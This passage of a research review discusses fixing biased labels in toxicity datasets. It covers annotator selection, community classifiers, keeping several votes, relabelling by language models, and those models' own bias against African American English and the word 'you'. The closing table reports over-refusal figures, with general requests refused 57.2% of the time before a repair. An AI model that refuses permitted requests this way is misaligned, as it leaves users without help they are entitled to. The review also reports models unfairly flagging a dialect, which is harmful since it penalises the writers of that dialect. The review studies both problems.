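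Even so, six language models each gave the original and the translation different sentiment labels in between 15% and 53% of pairs. The cause could be bias or small changes in meaning. Either way, a label based on a translation depends heavily on which model is used. A person who speaks AAE can judge the original without a translation.

### Who should relabel

Replacing the annotators changes some labels much more than others. *Annotators with Attitudes* describes two surveys of Americans. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five anti-Black, five in African American English and five with swearing. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, and two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators read each post. The researchers used a word list to sort the larger set by type of swearing, but people gave all the ratings.

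In the 15-post survey, people who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). For the AAE posts, the correlation was only 0.09, and none of the measured beliefs was significantly related to how offensive people found those posts. Choosing annotators by their beliefs would therefore affect how much anti-Black text a classifier learns to catch far more than how often it flags ordinary AAE.

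The AAE posts in that survey contained no slurs, though. In the larger set, which allowed slurs, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference in racism ratings was largest for posts containing the "-a" form of the N-word, at more than twice the difference for AAE posts in general.

Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Hiring Black annotators may still be a good idea, but race is a poor substitute for knowing the dialect and the context. Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect lowered their offensiveness ratings. Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts.

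Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, suggest a way to choose texts for such people to review. They trained a classifier for each of five communities, including African Americans and South Asians, on comments from that community's Reddit forums. They reasoned that people usually avoid what their own community finds taboo, so a text that closely resembles a community's normal writing is unlikely to be taboo there.

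Khalid and colleagues applied these classifiers to texts labelled as hateful, offensive or similar in existing datasets. The African American classifier gave high scores to 30% of the offensive tweets in the Davidson dataset, and the South Asian one gave high scores to 25% of the hateful posts from the social network Gab. They count these results as signs of bias. However, each classifier was trained only to distinguish one community's forums from the other four, so a high score may just mean that the text was about sport or music. A community's ordinary conversation can also include hostile remarks about outsiders.

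The small check with community members is more convincing. Two African Americans and two South Asians, all active Reddit users, judged texts that their own community's classifier had scored highly. No word list is known to have produced the labels or the verdicts they reviewed.

| Texts reviewed | Both members called it harmless | Both members called it offensive or hateful | Members disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
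| 80 flagged comments, African American | 27 | 31 | 22 |
| 78 flagged comments, South Asian | 60 | 3 | 15 |
| 50 tweets labelled offensive, African American | 30 | 9 | 11 |
| 23 tweets labelled offensive, South Asian | 19 | 0 | 4 |

Both South Asian readers cleared a comment that used a swear word to complain about biryani. The researchers chose texts where they expected community members to overrule the label, so these figures don't estimate the error rate of a whole dataset. The figures do suggest that community scores could direct scarce reviewers to likely mistakes, as Khalid and colleagues propose.

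A developer must also decide how many readers it takes to overturn a label. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four people who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 comments from German newspapers. The original labels are not known to have come from a word list. Each reader disagreed with between 16 and 26 of the labels, but all four agreed that a label was wrong in only five cases, so any one reader acting alone would have changed at least three times as many labels as a rule requiring all four to agree. The readers also said that between 18 and 45 of the comments lacked the context needed to judge them accurately.

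### Keeping several labels

Instead of settling each disagreement, a developer can store every annotator's vote. Suppose a share s of the annotators call a post harmful. The classifier can then train to minimise

−s × log p − (1 − s) × log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of harm that it predicts. This is smallest when p equals s. If two of five annotators object to a post, the classifier aims for 40%. A majority vote would have told it to aim for zero.

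Garg and colleagues use nearly the same example and argue that majority labels hide how much people disagree about toxicity. *Annotators with Attitudes* likewise recommends modelling the spread of ratings, either for individual annotators or for groups with particular identities or beliefs. Neither reports a measured reduction in over-blocking.

Storing the votes helps a minority only if the developer also knows which group cast them. Suppose group B uses a greeting that 10% of its annotators call harmful, compared with 60% of the other annotators. If group B makes up 10% of all annotators, 55% of the total call the greeting harmful, and the classifier learns that it probably is. Keeping the two groups' votes separate lets the developer see that the people who use the greeting rarely object to it. Annotators can agree to provide their group membership, so the developer does not have to guess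 the identities of users.

This doesn't settle disagreement within group B, which can be severe, as the low agreement on reclaimed slurs showed.

More votes also make measurements more reliable. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million comments from news sites, most of which had at least four raters. No word list is known to have influenced the ratings. When the majority vote decided each comment's label, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. With one randomly chosen vote per comment, the figure was 1.63.

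### Relabelling by language models

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) points out that relabelling a website's old data each time its rules change is often impractical. A language model that reads a written policy can relabel the data much faster.

Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, come closest to relabelling keyword-labelled data this way. For FutureAGI, a company that makes guard models, they combined public and private datasets on toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to override a model's instructions. After reading samples, they concluded that many of the labels came from keyword tagging, though they don't say in which datasets. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro reason about each text, explain its judgement and propose a label, then checked samples of the proposed changes.

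The relabelling changed 20.9% of the labels on 48,218 texts. It changed 9,738 labels from harmful to harmless and only 341 from harmless to harmful, a ratio of 29 to 1. In the two-group example, correcting every label would remove 882 harmful labels and add 160, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. The ratio may be higher in the relabelling because the company's datasets contained few harmful texts with harmless labels, or because Gemini was too lenient.

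The results can't settle this because the 48,218 texts include the test set, so the high score of the company's guard model partly reflects agreement with Gemini. Avinash and colleagues didn't train a model on the old labels for comparison or measure error rates for particular groups.

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) uses people more selectively. The researchers write a policy, and a language model rewords it without changing its meaning. A GPT-4 tool then labels the same texts under both wordings, and people read only the texts whose labels differ. The researchers revise the policy and repeat the process until the two sets of labels closely match (F1 above 0.9).

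This method finds ambiguous rules efficiently, but it will miss any bias that doesn't depend on the wording. If the tool labels an AAE greeting toxic under both versions, nobody reads it. The method also leaves out rules that require guessing the author's intentions, which excludes many reclaimed slurs. The small model trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment. Chakrabarti and colleagues report no results by dialect.

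#### Finding the harm that the list missed

Language models may be more useful for the 160 harmful posts that a list can't find. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the written policy of the social network Bluesky and 4,000 posts that the researchers had labelled themselves. Adding detailed rules to short descriptions of each kind of harm roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%.

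People found 27 harmful posts in a random sample of 1,000. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 caught 18 of these and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. GPT-5.6 caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35. The researchers' labels are not known to have come from a word list.

If Gemini did equally well on the 18,878 unmarked posts in the two-group example, it would flag about 290 harmless posts and 107 of the 160 harmful ones. People would therefore find about 107 harmful posts by reading the roughly 400 it flagged, while 400 random posts would contain only three or four. The real figures could be quite different, since harm without a listed word may be harder to recognise. Majumdar and colleagues give no error rates by dialect or identity, so the model might find less of one group's harm than another's.

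#### The relabelling model's own bias

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 20 messages, each in standard English and in AAE. Eighteen of the models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference was 9.1 percentage points. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 20 messages, all constructed for the test. But the models came from nine organisations and nearly all showed the gap, so switching to another model may not help. No word list is known to have shaped these models' labels.

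The damage from such a bias depends on which posts the model relabels. Suppose group B writes in AAE and the model wrongly marks an extra 9.1% of the group's harmless posts as harmful. If the model checks only the posts that the list marked, this adds about 71 wrong labels, far fewer than the 784 it replaces. If it labels all 9,800 harmless posts, it adds about 890, more than the list's 784.

A model can also react to a word that no blocklist would contain. Yue and Vance found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of harmless news comments without the word "you", but 51% of those that used it four or more times. For a single human rater, the rates were 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled a friendly recommendation to read an article as toxic when it said "you" and as harmless when it said "they". All seven models in the study had this bias to some degree.

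The problem did not show up in overall agreement with people. Haiku's numerical ratings agreed with the crowd slightly better than the labels from Google's Gemma did (a kappa of 0.31 compared with 0.26). Yet Haiku rated toxicity as rising deeper into a conversation, where people address each other more, while both Gemma and the crowd rated it as falling. A relabelling model could similarly agree well with people on average and still treat one dialect unfairly.

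Yue and Vance propose correcting the measurements with a sample of human labels. In the simplest case, with posts chosen at random,

corrected rate = model's rate on all posts + average of (human label − model label) on the checked posts.

If a model marks 11% of group B's posts as harmful, and people who check a sample of those posts find that rate nine points too high, the corrected rate is 2%. The full method chooses the posts for which a human label would help most, and adjusts for that choice. In simulations, it gave reliable uncertainty ranges with 250 or more human labels. It corrects the rate for a whole group, which is useful for an audit, but it doesn't identify which of the unchecked labels are wrong.

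### Repairs that leave the labels alone

Some methods change only how a classifier trains on the labels it has. Explanation-based penalties discourage it from relying on particular words. Garg and colleagues describe a version that minimises

ordinary error + α × Σ (importance of word w)²,

summed over the identity terms in a text, where α sets the strength of the penalty. It reduced false positives on posts from Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The developer has to know the misleading words beforehand, so it would not have caught "football".

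Reweighting makes some examples count more than others. Garg and colleagues describe a classifier that gave extra weight to harmless comments mentioning an identity, and also learned to predict which identity a comment mentioned. It was better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones for every identity group. Balanced sampling, described earlier, works similarly. However, Serrano and colleagues showed that reweighting can leave the bias in the model.

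Xia and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce false positives for AAE. This method penalises a classifier if its internal representation of a text reveals the dialect. Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement as small.

All three methods are poorly suited to labels that come directly from a list, because discouraging a classifier from using a listed word pushes it to rely on other signs of who is writing.

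Seed deletion is the only repair in the table with a clear test on labels made by matching words, and those labels were topics rather than judgements of harm.

| Repair | What it changes | Reduction measured | Cost in missed harm | Tested on list-made labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the marked posts (hypothetical example) | Labels | Wrong harmful labels: 882 to 0 | None added, but 160 harmful posts stay unmarked | Calculation only |
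| Seed deletion | Words in the training texts | Newsgroup accuracy: 80.1% to 86.4% | Not applicable | Yes, for topics |
| Adding harmless examples | Mix of training texts | Differences in false positives between identity terms: down 29% | Not reported separately | No |
| Telling annotators the dialect | How people label | AAE tweets judged possibly offensive: 42.5% to 33.1% | Not measured | No |
| Debiased training, Zhou and colleagues | Training method | False positives with swear words: 64.7% to 44.6% | About 9% fewer toxic tweets caught | No |
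| Training on the hardest third, Zhou and colleagues | Choice of training texts | False positives for AAE: 16.8% to 13.7% | About 1% fewer toxic tweets caught | No |
| Relabelling by translation, Zhou and colleagues | Labels | False positives for AAE: 16.8% to 12.7% | Unclear; F1 score fell by 0.7 | No |
| Relabelling by Gemini, Avinash and colleagues | Labels | 9,738 harmful labels removed from 48,218 texts | Not measured | Possibly, in part |
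| Explanation-based penalty | Training method | Fewer false positives | Not reported | No |
| Balanced sampling | How often training uses each example | Average gap between dialects: 5.2 to 3.0 points | Not reported separately | No |
| Adversarial training | Training method | Fewer false positives for AAE | Little change in overall performance | No |
| Matched harmless requests | Mix of training requests | Refusals of general requests: 57.2% to 21.1% | Harmful requests not refused: 1.4% to 8.0% | No |
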